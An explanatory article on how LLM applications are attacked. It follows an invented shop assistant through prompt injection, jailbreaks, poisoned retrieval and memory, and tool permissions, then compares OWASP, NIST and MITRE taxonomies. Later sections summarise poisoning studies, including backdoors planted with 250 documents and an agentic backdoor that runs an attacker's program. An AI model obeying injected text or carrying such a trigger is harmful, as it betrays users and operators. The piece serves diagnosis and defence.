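# "The AI was tricked": how to tell which part of an LLM application was attacked

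## What an LLM application is made of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given, using patterns from a very large body of example text. Companies usually offer the public an LLM application, a product that surrounds the model with instructions, data sources, tools and filters. Each of these parts is a component that can fail or be attacked separately from the others. The application's attack surface is every place where an attacker can insert or change something.

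Journalists often write that "the AI" was tricked, whichever component the attack went through. Lacsina's *Hackers tricked Meta AI into hijacking Instagram accounts*, from June 2026, is about a tool that let Meta's support assistant change the email address on an account. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* is about a text file that an agent read as its instructions. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, is about false notes in an assistant's long-term store.

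The verb is the same each time, and readers can't tell from it what broke. The downloads headline at least mentions how the text arrived. The Instagram headlines differ even on who was at fault. Lacsina's presents the chatbot as the victim, while Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) blames it. Neither mentions the chatbot's power to change an email address.

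The repair depends on which component was attacked. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a fix may involve changing the prompt or the retrieval filter, reducing tool permissions, switching to another version of the model, deleting stored memories or retraining.

### One question, followed through a shop's assistant

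In an invented example, an online kitchenware shop runs a customer assistant. The assistant has a model bought from a supplier, a system prompt, an index of help pages, a memory of past customers, an order-lookup tool, a refund tool, an input filter and an output filter. A customer writes that her kettle came with a cracked lid and she wants her money back.

Her message first goes through the input filter, a small program that scores messages for abuse and known attack patterns. The filter lets the message pass and adds nothing to what the model will receive. A filter is one kind of guardrail, a term for any measure against unwanted input, output or action. Other guardrails include a refusal that a developer has trained into the model and a spending limit in the payment software. "The guardrail failed" is therefore about as vague as "the AI was tricked" unless the speaker says which guardrail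 failed and at what level.

The shop's software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation. A developer at the shop wrote this one in the spring, instructing the assistant to be polite, to discuss only the shop's goods, and to refund damaged items within thirty days of delivery. The same developer wrote the descriptions of the two tools, which come next.

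The next part is memory, text that an application stores from one session and adds to the context of later ones. This customer asked about a late parcel in March, and the application kept a two-line note. The model wrote the note from what she had typed, so she influenced its content too.

The software then does retrieval, which means it fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the context so that the model can answer from them. It searches the index for passages close in meaning to the customer's message and finds the returns page, which shop staff wrote. The indexing program also copied comments that other customers left below the page, and one of those comments goes into the context with the page. The customer's own message comes last.

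The model first writes a request to look up her order. The software runs the lookup and appends the result to the context: one kettle, £38, delivered nine days ago, with the courier's remark that the box was dented. The software sends the whole context back to the model, which writes a second request, for a £38 refund. The software passes that request to the payment provider and appends the confirmation. The model writes a reply on its third run. The output filter checks the reply for things like other customers' addresses, the customer reads it, and the application stores a new note in memory.

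By then the context holds text from the shop's developer, the staff who write its help pages, a stranger who left a comment, a courier, the customer and the model itself. The assistant should follow instructions only from the developer and the customer.

### One sequence of tokens

Before text from these authors reaches the model, the software splits it all into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and joins them into one sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for models, every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developer has trained it for chat. A conversation shown on screen as a list of messages becomes one such sequence, with special tokens marking where the user's turn or the assistant's turn begins.

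These role labels are conventions that differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model. One puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a speaker label before every turn. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. If the developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn what they mean in training.

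Developers also want the labels to carry authority. System text should outrank user text, and the model should treat tool output as material to use, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far the labels determine what happens inside a model. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could pick up only the label's effect.

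Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the label. This was only one conversation, but they found the same pattern in other models, using text that sounded like a user and was labelled as tool output.

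Prompt injection exploits this weakness through untrusted text that the model follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if it arrives in a document, a page or a tool result. In the shop, the stranger's comment and the courier's remark could each carry an indirect injection, while the customer's message could carry a direct one. Natanzi and Tang trace the problem to the use of plain language in these systems for data, instructions, policies and plans to execute. In their view, delimiters and system prompts help but provide much weaker separation than cryptography would.

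A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid, such as when a customer talks the shop's assistant into explaining how to break into a neighbour's house. An attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection, since a user may get the forbidden answer by passing off a message as the developer's instructions. But an injection need not break any safety policy. For example, a comment below the returns page might make the assistant recommend a rival shop.

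### The model asks and the software acts

A tool call is a request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The developer supplies a schema for each tool, which gives its name, its purpose and the details it needs. When a tool seems to be needed, the model's response contains the tool's name and those details, such as an order number and an amount for a refund tool. The application extracts them, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. This repeats as long as the model's responses contain tool requests. The model receives the schema and the result, but never the tool's code. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the application usually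 receives a record of it afterwards.

The model's request for £38 passes through ordinary code, which the shop controls, before any money moves. That code can check the order number against the customer's login, or it can pay out whatever the request contains. If money goes to the wrong person, the model wrote a bad request and the shop's code executed it. A report that hackers tricked the assistant describes, at most, the bad request and leaves out the code that executed it.

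How much damage an attack can do depends on what the application's tools can do. Aalto University's course page *Attacking LLM Systems* contrasts a tool that can only search documentation with one that can change tickets, send messages or delete records. A manipulated model gives a bad answer with the first tool but leaves a changed record with the second. Similarly, Natanzi and Tang say that an attacker's words can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent with write access to a database.

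### How the model reached the shop

The customer's question took perhaps a minute to handle. Several organisations had already worked on the model, over a much longer period.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, and training is the process that sets them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. When the model makes a mistake on its training material, an algorithm adjusts these strengths to improve its performance. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour as rules, and nobody can look up a sentence in the weights the way they could in a file. The model described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion parameters, which are for practical purposes its weights.

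Models are trained in stages. The Instella developers released the weights from every major stage, so its training order is public: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, describes the same sequence.

- Pretraining takes up a huge corpus of text, much of it from the web. It yields a base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. Mid-training and the long-context extension carry this on with more selective data and longer documents.
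- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. For a chat model the examples are conversations with the role labels in place, and from these the model learns what the labels mean.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, a better and a worse one, and shifts the weights towards the better.
- In reinforcement learning the model produces answers of its own, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

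Safety training has no separate place in either list. Developers do it after pretraining, largely with the same methods, by adding examples in which the right response is to refuse or to answer with care. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as its grammar and factual knowledge, and later training can weaken it. Natanzi and Tang warn that even harmless training material can do this, because fine-tuning for a specialized field rewards the model for doing the task and not for staying within its safety limits.

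The shop's supplier did that kind of fine-tuning. It started from an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights, because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to an estimate by Bengio and colleagues. The supplier trained this model further on retail conversations and sold the result to the shop, which runs a copy on its own servers.

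A downloaded model is a package of files, of which the weights are the largest. It also includes a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), usually a template for the role labels, and sometimes code that runs as soon as the model loads. It may also include an adapter, a small file of additional weights that modifies the model. Natanzi and Tang point out that a hostile adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and that a manipulated tokenizer can alter how the model receives dangerous strings. Model files are large and opaque, so a buyer is unlikely to spot either problem by inspecting them.

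Once the shop has installed its copy of the weights, a conversation passes through the context without changing them, unless somebody later uses the logs for training. The original developer can publish a better version, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall open weights after their release. The shop's assistant will run on the old weights until the shop replaces them.

### Who can write to each component

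An assistant stops using a false statement in a customer's message when the conversation ends, but if the statement is in memory, it can come back much later. In a scenario TechRadar takes from the security firm Forcepoint, an assistant picks up a false note from a web page about travel and repeats it to its user a month later, when a flight has fallen through. If the statement is in the training data, it could still be there after all of the shop's conversations have ended.

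Natanzi and Tang similarly group attackers by what each can reach: a user who can only send prompts, an outsider who controls a web page, someone with influence over training data, someone who can tamper with model files, and an insider. For the shop's assistant, the access looks like this:

| Component | Who can write to it | When | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text the developer collects from the web; the developer's data staff | Before pretraining | Until the shop replaces the model |
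| Fine-tuning and safety-training data | The original developer, the supplier, and the people who write or rate examples for them | After pretraining, and again whenever someone fine-tunes the model | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Weights, adapters, tokenizer and loading code | The developer, the supplier, and anyone with write access to the files at the download site or on the shop's servers | From packaging until the server loads the files | Until the shop installs a clean copy |
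| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop's developers | At each release | Until the next edit |
| Index of help pages | Shop staff; other customers, through comments | At any time, with effect from the next indexing run | Until the shop cleans the index |
| Memory | The application, from what customers type and what the model reads | During or after a session | Until someone deletes the entry |
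| Customer's message | The customer | During the conversation | One conversation, unless part of it goes into memory |
| Tool results | The order system; couriers and customers, through the fields they fill in | When the software runs the tool | One conversation, but the text returns with every lookup until someone corrects the record |
| Tools and their permissions | The shop's developers and administrators | At each release or change of settings | Until someone changes the code or the settings |
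| Input and output filters | The shop's developers, or the company that supplies the filter | At each update | Until the next update |

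## The questions to ask of a claim that an AI was tricked

Anyone who wants to judge a claim that an AI was tricked, or to make one properly, needs the answers to six questions:

1. Who attacked, and what could they write or change?
2. Which component failed first?
3. What was the system supposed to do?
4. Which guardrails were on?
5. How often did the attack work?
6. What followed?

### What goes wrong without the answers

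A reader who doesn't know what an attacker could write to can't tell how many other people could repeat the attack. Suppose a researcher gets the kitchenware shop's assistant to promise free kettles. If she did it by posting a comment below a help page, any customer could do the same. But if the shop gave her write access to the index for the test, an outsider would have to break in first.

There may also have been no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives a definition of prompt injection from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones. A customer who pastes in an old email from the shop might accidentally change the assistant's behaviour, and a reporter could easily describe that as an attack.

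Trouble often becomes visible in a different component from the one that failed first. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides each attack on a healthcare assistant into preconditions, execution and impact. In its simplest example, the precondition is a way to put text in front of the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic. The execution is a prompt injection, and the impact is a leak of patient records. If the attacker intercepted traffic, the network connection failed first. A developer who knows only that the model obeyed a bad instruction may work on the model and leave the connection unsecured. Other leaks can also lead developers to fix the wrong component. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against leaking memorised training data does nothing about a search tool that returns documents the user has no right to read.

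Whether the assistant misbehaved depends on what the shop wanted from it. A refund on day 60 breaks the thirty-day rule, but if nobody told the assistant or the payment code about the rule, the refund was the shop's mistake and not the result of a trick. Similarly, a user who extracts a chatbot's system prompt may have achieved very little. Natanzi and Tang consider such a leak minor if the prompt contains only general guidance, and serious if it contains passwords or private data.

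Guardrails differ between products built on the same model, and between settings of the same product. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, in which any other browser extension could make the assistant read the user's Gmail. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold rated the problem high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then reads the mail silently. A report that omits this setting would mislead some users about their risk. It is also a mistake to test a bare model and blame a product. Someone who downloads the shop's open-weight model and gets burglary advice from it on a laptop has tested the model's safety training, but not the shop's filters.

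A screenshot records one success. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a message can work once and then fail ten times, and people rarely post the failures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which an attack reached its stated goal. Without that rate, a reader can't tell a fluke from a dependable method. Even a low rate is worrying if the attacker can keep trying for free.

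The last question is what the consequences were, because they can differ greatly between attacks that sound alike. DCOD, a French-language security site, describes two attacks on developers' tools that would both fit a headline about a hijacked AI tool. In one, somebody altered the instructions in an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the destructive part from running. In the other, an unofficial package called postmark-mcp secretly added an extra recipient to emails from about 300 organisations.

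### The assistant that promised 90 days

In the invented shop, several customers want refunds on goods that arrived two months ago. The assistant told them they had 90 days to request a refund. The system prompt contains the actual limit, which is 30 days.

A programmer can usually trace a wrong number in ordinary software through the code. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on LLM applications rarely have such clear symptoms, because the failures depend on context. It recommends logging the identity, source, search rank and last update of every document the application retrieves, along with the results of its tools.

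The shop's staff should therefore start with the log of an affected conversation, before they restart or clean anything. They need the full context that the model received, because the transcript on the customer's screen leaves most of it out. They should search that context for "90", "three months" and other wordings, and for invisible characters, which Zhang and colleagues would count automatically. If the number isn't there, they should suspect the model. If it is, the log will show whether it came from the customer, a help page, memory, a tool or a developer who mistyped the system prompt.

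Finding the number doesn't prove that it caused the answer, because the correct number was in the context too. A separate test is needed for each possible cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A pushy customer | Ask the same question in a new session, from a new account | The new session gives 30 days, and the old log has the customer insisting on 90 |
| A false note in memory | Ask in a new session from the affected customer's account, with memory on and then off | 90 days with memory, 30 without |
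| A planted or outdated help page | Ask from a new account, with retrieval on and then off | 90 days with retrieval, 30 without |
| False tool data | Call the order-lookup tool directly, without the model | The tool's own result contains a 90-day period |
| An altered model | Send the logged context to the installed model and to a known-good copy | The installed model gives 90 days, the good copy 30 |
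| Poisoned training data | Send the logged context to the model as it was before the supplier's fine-tuning, and search the supplier's examples | The earlier model gives 30 days, and the examples contain planted answers with 90 |
| Plain model error | Send the logged context many times to both the installed model and the known-good copy | Both sometimes give 90 days, and nobody can find a source for the number |

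Even before anyone runs a test, the number of affected customers narrows the list of parts that may have been attacked. A pushy customer can change his own conversation, and perhaps his own memory note, but that wouldn't explain why a dozen other customers got wrong answers.

The staff have to repeat each test because the model's answers vary. If the assistant gives the wrong period in one answer out of five, a single correct answer with retrieval off is almost no evidence that retrieval caused the error, since the assistant was already right four times in five. If turning retrieval off had no effect, twenty correct answers in a row would happen only about 1% of the time.

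Turning retrieval off removes the correct returns page along with any false comment, so the answer might change for either reason. It's better to resend the logged context with only the suspect passage removed.

A known-good copy of the model is one whose files, including the tokenizer, the role-label template and any adapter, match the supplier's originals. The staff can check this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. But this comparison can only reveal changes made after the supplier computed the hashes. If the supplier trained the model on poisoned data, the known-good copy has the same fault.

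Poisoned training data and plain error are therefore the hardest pair to tell apart. The supplier's retail conversations may well include some from shops that do offer 90 days, so the model could have picked up the number without anyone intending harm. The shop can't tell from its own logs which happened, and Zhang and colleagues leave training-stage attacks out of their monitoring scheme. The supplier would have to search its training examples.

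One cause can also produce another. If a help page led the assistant to promise 90 days, the application may have stored that promise in the customer's memory note. The staff could then delete the page and find that new customers get the right answer while earlier customers still get the wrong answer. The staff therefore need to run the tests again after each repair.

Suppose the logs of twelve affected conversations all contain the same comment from below the returns page, in which a stranger claims that the shop has extended refunds to 90 days. From new accounts, the assistant gives 90 days in 17 of 20 runs with the comment and in none of 20 without it. The shop could then report:

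> A member of the public posted a false refund period below a help page, and our indexing program copied it into the assistant's sources. The assistant should have followed our 30-day rule, but it gave the false period to at least twelve customers and did so again in 17 of 20 tests. Our input filter was on, but it checks only customers' messages. Our payment software blocked all the late refunds.

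That answers the six questions, but the shop still doesn't know why the stranger wrote the comment. He may have wanted to cause trouble, or may have remembered an old Christmas offer.

### What the published lists sort by

Security specialists have several standard vocabularies for these failures. Each vocabulary classifies failures differently, so you can answer only some of the six questions with a label from one of them.

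The best known is probably the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a new edition of which OWASP (2026) released in August. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. In the new one, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the vote counted for 75% and data on real incidents for 25%. ReversingLabs explains that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers to find the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote and the incident data sometimes produced different rankings, notably for prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

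DCOD describes how OWASP arranges the ten entries in three rings, with an attack moving from the outside to the centre. The numbers below are the entries' ranks.

- **Entry points:** prompt injection (1), supply chain (4), and data and model poisoning (5).
- **Amplifiers:** excessive agency (3), which means giving a model more power to act than it needs; hidden context exposure (8), such as a leaked system prompt; vector and embedding weaknesses (9), which affect the search by meaning that retrieval relies on; and improper output handling (10), where software uses the model's output without checking it.
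- **Impacts:** sensitive information disclosure (2), unbounded consumption (6), which means runaway use of computing or money, and misinformation (7).

OWASP therefore ranks causes and consequences in the same list, and one incident will often belong under several entries. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the poisoning entry includes material planted for retrieval, so the stranger's refund comment belongs there, and its result falls under misinformation. If the comment had ordered the assistant to announce 90 days, it would clearly be prompt injection as well, with the same effect on customers. If the stranger had filled it with search words so that it came up for every question, the entry for vector and embedding weaknesses would apply too.

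Respan also warns that the numbers change between editions. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 list and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 one, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous. OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Help Net Security reports that the main list covers a model as a component, while the agent list applies when the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. The shop's assistant has all three, so the shop's staff would need both lists.

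The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, which also covers systems that only classify or predict. Updated in 2025, it sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A report that maps its findings from OWASP "to NIST" may be using a different NIST document. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists nine frameworks to which OWASP links its entries, and neither of the two from NIST is AI 100-2.

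MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, is organized by the attacker's steps. Each step has an aim, called a tactic, such as getting access or taking data out, and a method, called a technique. One incident normally has several entries because an attacker takes several steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi combined ATLAS with OWASP's list and ordinary threats to computer infrastructure to describe their healthcare assistant.

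Natanzi and Tang classify attacks by where they happen in eight stages of a system's life: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. For each attack they also record the attacker's access, the mechanism, the security goal at stake and the type of defence. They deliberately allow an attack to have several labels. In one of their examples, a poisoned document contains an indirect prompt injection, hidden with unusual characters, that extracts the system prompt and triggers a tool with too many permissions. They also consider "poisoning" too vague by itself, since an attacker could poison training data, a help page, a tool description or memory.

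For the refund comment, the four vocabularies give roughly these labels:

| Vocabulary | Labels for the refund comment | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Data and model poisoning; misinformation; perhaps prompt injection | Which component failed first; what followed |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | An attack on a deployed generative system that damages the integrity of its answers | Who attacked, and with what access |
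| MITRE ATLAS | One technique for planting the text and another for its effect | Which component failed first; what followed |
| Natanzi and Tang (2026) | Retrieval and memory; an attacker who controls outside content; integrity | Who attacked, and with what access; which component failed first |

None of these labels includes how often the attack worked or which guardrails were on.

### "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection"

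Specialists disagree about how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection, in which text from a web form becomes part of a command to a database. He uses the term only when software combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. By that definition, talking a model into giving forbidden advice is jailbreaking but not prompt injection if the model has no developer instructions.

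OWASP has treated jailbreaking and prompt injection as much more closely related. Its *LLM01*, from an early edition of the Top 10, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes a model to disregard its safety protocols. FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025) criticizes people for using the words interchangeably, but explains the difference by quoting OWASP's sentence. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* agrees with Willison that the techniques are distinct, though each can help the other. Natanzi and Tang fall somewhere in between, saying jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal.

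The two sides mostly start from different definitions of prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 wording covers any input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's wishes, so practically every jailbreak of a product counts. A narrower definition covers only untrusted text that the model takes for trusted instructions, which leaves out many jailbreaks.

Willison's distinction is more useful for judging an incident, because it separates the attacker from the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim and the attacker may never have opened the application. The defences also differ, since a filter for dangerous subjects might catch a request for burglary advice but would miss a hidden instruction to recommend a rival shop. Readers of a count of "prompt injection" incidents should check whether it includes jailbreaks.

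### Are they all one flaw?

These attacks may all have the same cause. Jason Soroko, of the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that instructions and data share one channel, the context window. Database developers solved a similar problem with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so the database never runs the text as a command. Soroko says there is no equivalent for language models, so defences can make an attack less likely but can't rule it out. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI, said people there once expected that enough care would prevent most prompt injection, as with SQL injection, but that they were wrong.

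This is a good explanation of prompt injection. It covers instructions in a customer's message, a web page, a memory note, a tool result or an image, as well as jailbreaks in which a user passes off a message as the developer's instructions. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a passage can have more influence inside a model than its role label.

But it doesn't cover every jailbreak. Even if engineers built a model with a separate channel for data, a customer's request for burglary advice would arrive through the instruction channel, because customers are allowed to give instructions. The model would still have to recognise that it should refuse the request, and its safety training might fail.

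Separate channels would also not stop the false refund period. The stranger's comment contained no instruction, only a wrong fact in a place where the assistant looks for facts. A model that treated the comment as data could still rely on it. Similarly, Respan says that many attacks covered by OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses succeed even though the retrieved text contains no instructions.

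The one-channel argument applies even less to altered weights. If somebody replaces the shop's model file, the assistant can misbehave even when its context contains only a legitimate system prompt and question. Poisoned training data also damages the weights before any customer uses the assistant. Every training example, good or bad, is meant to change the model's behaviour, so even if one could say that training mixes data with instructions, a separate channel wouldn't fix the problem. The developer has to find out which examples to trust.

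Some attacks on AI products depend on ordinary programming mistakes. As Constantin describes the attack on Claude for Chrome, the assistant waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks but never checks that the click came from a person, so another extension can fake it with six lines of code. The task is genuine, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise any text as an instruction. The developer can fix this by checking that a person made the click. Constantin, however, groups this attack with three others from the same month and says that all four have the same flaw.

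Even when the shared channel is the cause, the fix depends on how the text got in and what it could do. Nagaraja and Bahsi distinguish controls that make a weak point harder to reach, those that make it harder to exploit, and those that limit the damage. The shop could keep strangers' instructions out of its help pages by no longer indexing comments, but someone would still have to delete any instruction already in a customer's memory note. The developer could keep out the courier's remarks by removing the free-text field from what the lookup tool returns. The shop can't stop customers from typing, so to protect against direct injection it needs payment code that checks the order and the delivery date before sending any money.

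## When the training data was poisoned

An attacker poisons training data by planting false or hostile text in the material a model learns from. The developer's own training run then changes the model, without the attacker ever touching it. If a developer had trained the shop's model on the false comment about refunds, the 90-day period could be in the weights, and deleting the comment from the index would not remove it.

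### How planted text changes a model

A text published on the web enters a training corpus only if the developer's crawler fetches the page, the software that extracts plain text keeps the passage, and the quality filters let it through. Training then adjusts the weights to make each token in the passage more probable after the ones before it, as it does for any other text in the corpus.

Poisoned training data can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a few hundred planted pages contain the same made-up word, followed each time by gibberish. Training on each page makes the model slightly more likely to produce gibberish after that word. The word occurs nowhere else, so no other training data counteracts the effect. A tester who doesn't know the word will probably never see the gibberish.

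A planted false belief needs no trigger. If poisoned pages claim that a brand of kettle is safe to boil dry, the model may repeat this to anyone who asks about the brand. The attacker has to compete with every accurate page about the brand, so an obscure brand is probably an easier target than a famous one. The falsehood is also easier to discover, since any customer can come across it.

Poisoning can also make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the share of training text that is corrupted to how well a model predicts clean text. That measure doesn't help in judging a backdoor, because a backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged.

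### Pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback

Almost anyone can try to poison pretraining data, since developers collect most of it from the web. If an attacker succeeds, the fault can reach every product that companies build on the model.

Fine-tuning data is harder to reach. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) points out that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that how practical this is has been studied less. In the shop's case, the data would be the supplier's retail conversations. A hostile contractor could add some in which the assistant approves any refund when the customer mentions a certain colour code.

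An attacker may be able to poison human feedback without writing any answers. Raters compare a chat model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who always prefers the harmful answer when a certain phrase is present could teach the reward model to do the same. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor at this stage.

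Anyone who claims that training data was poisoned should therefore say which data, because that determines who could have done it. The possible attackers include everyone who can post on a website in the first case, but perhaps only a few hundred people under contract in the others.

### The study of 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the pretraining corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

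The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each document had the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

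To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave the models 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the generated text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and a rise of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size. No model reliably acquired the backdoor from 100 documents.

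The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. The same calculation gives the other shares:

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
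| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0014% of the training text, and the attack failed. In the largest, the attack worked with 250 documents, even though their share of the text was only about a ninth as large. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicts success much better than their share does. The minimum could be lower than 250, because the team trained no models with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

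The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones were needed. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the planted behaviour was answering in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, again across a hundredfold range in the amount of clean data.

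These experiments leave out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers put the documents into the corpus themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get web pages into it. They planted nothing dangerous during pretraining, and they trained no model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic acknowledges in its own account that the main difficulty for attackers was already getting their pages into a corpus, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could make that page longer.

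The team also did not put its models through the full later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It tried a simplified version on models with the German backdoor, training them to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What researchers found in 2026

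Two teams have since worked on the missing steps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted web comment would reach a training corpus. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the tools used to build an open corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had one passed the filters.

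Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance of success per page. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need roughly 6,300. However, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might stop many of the comments. Other developers may also filter their data differently.

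Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they use it for training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack that Souly and colleagues studied but still allow a model to learn false claims.

But a false belief may not survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured which company's name each model assigned a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. A poisoned base model with 1.3 billion parameters assigned the attacker's choice a higher probability in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary chat training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points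 to 2.6.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor can survive later training much better. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a kind of file path found naturally on one company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. When triggered, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

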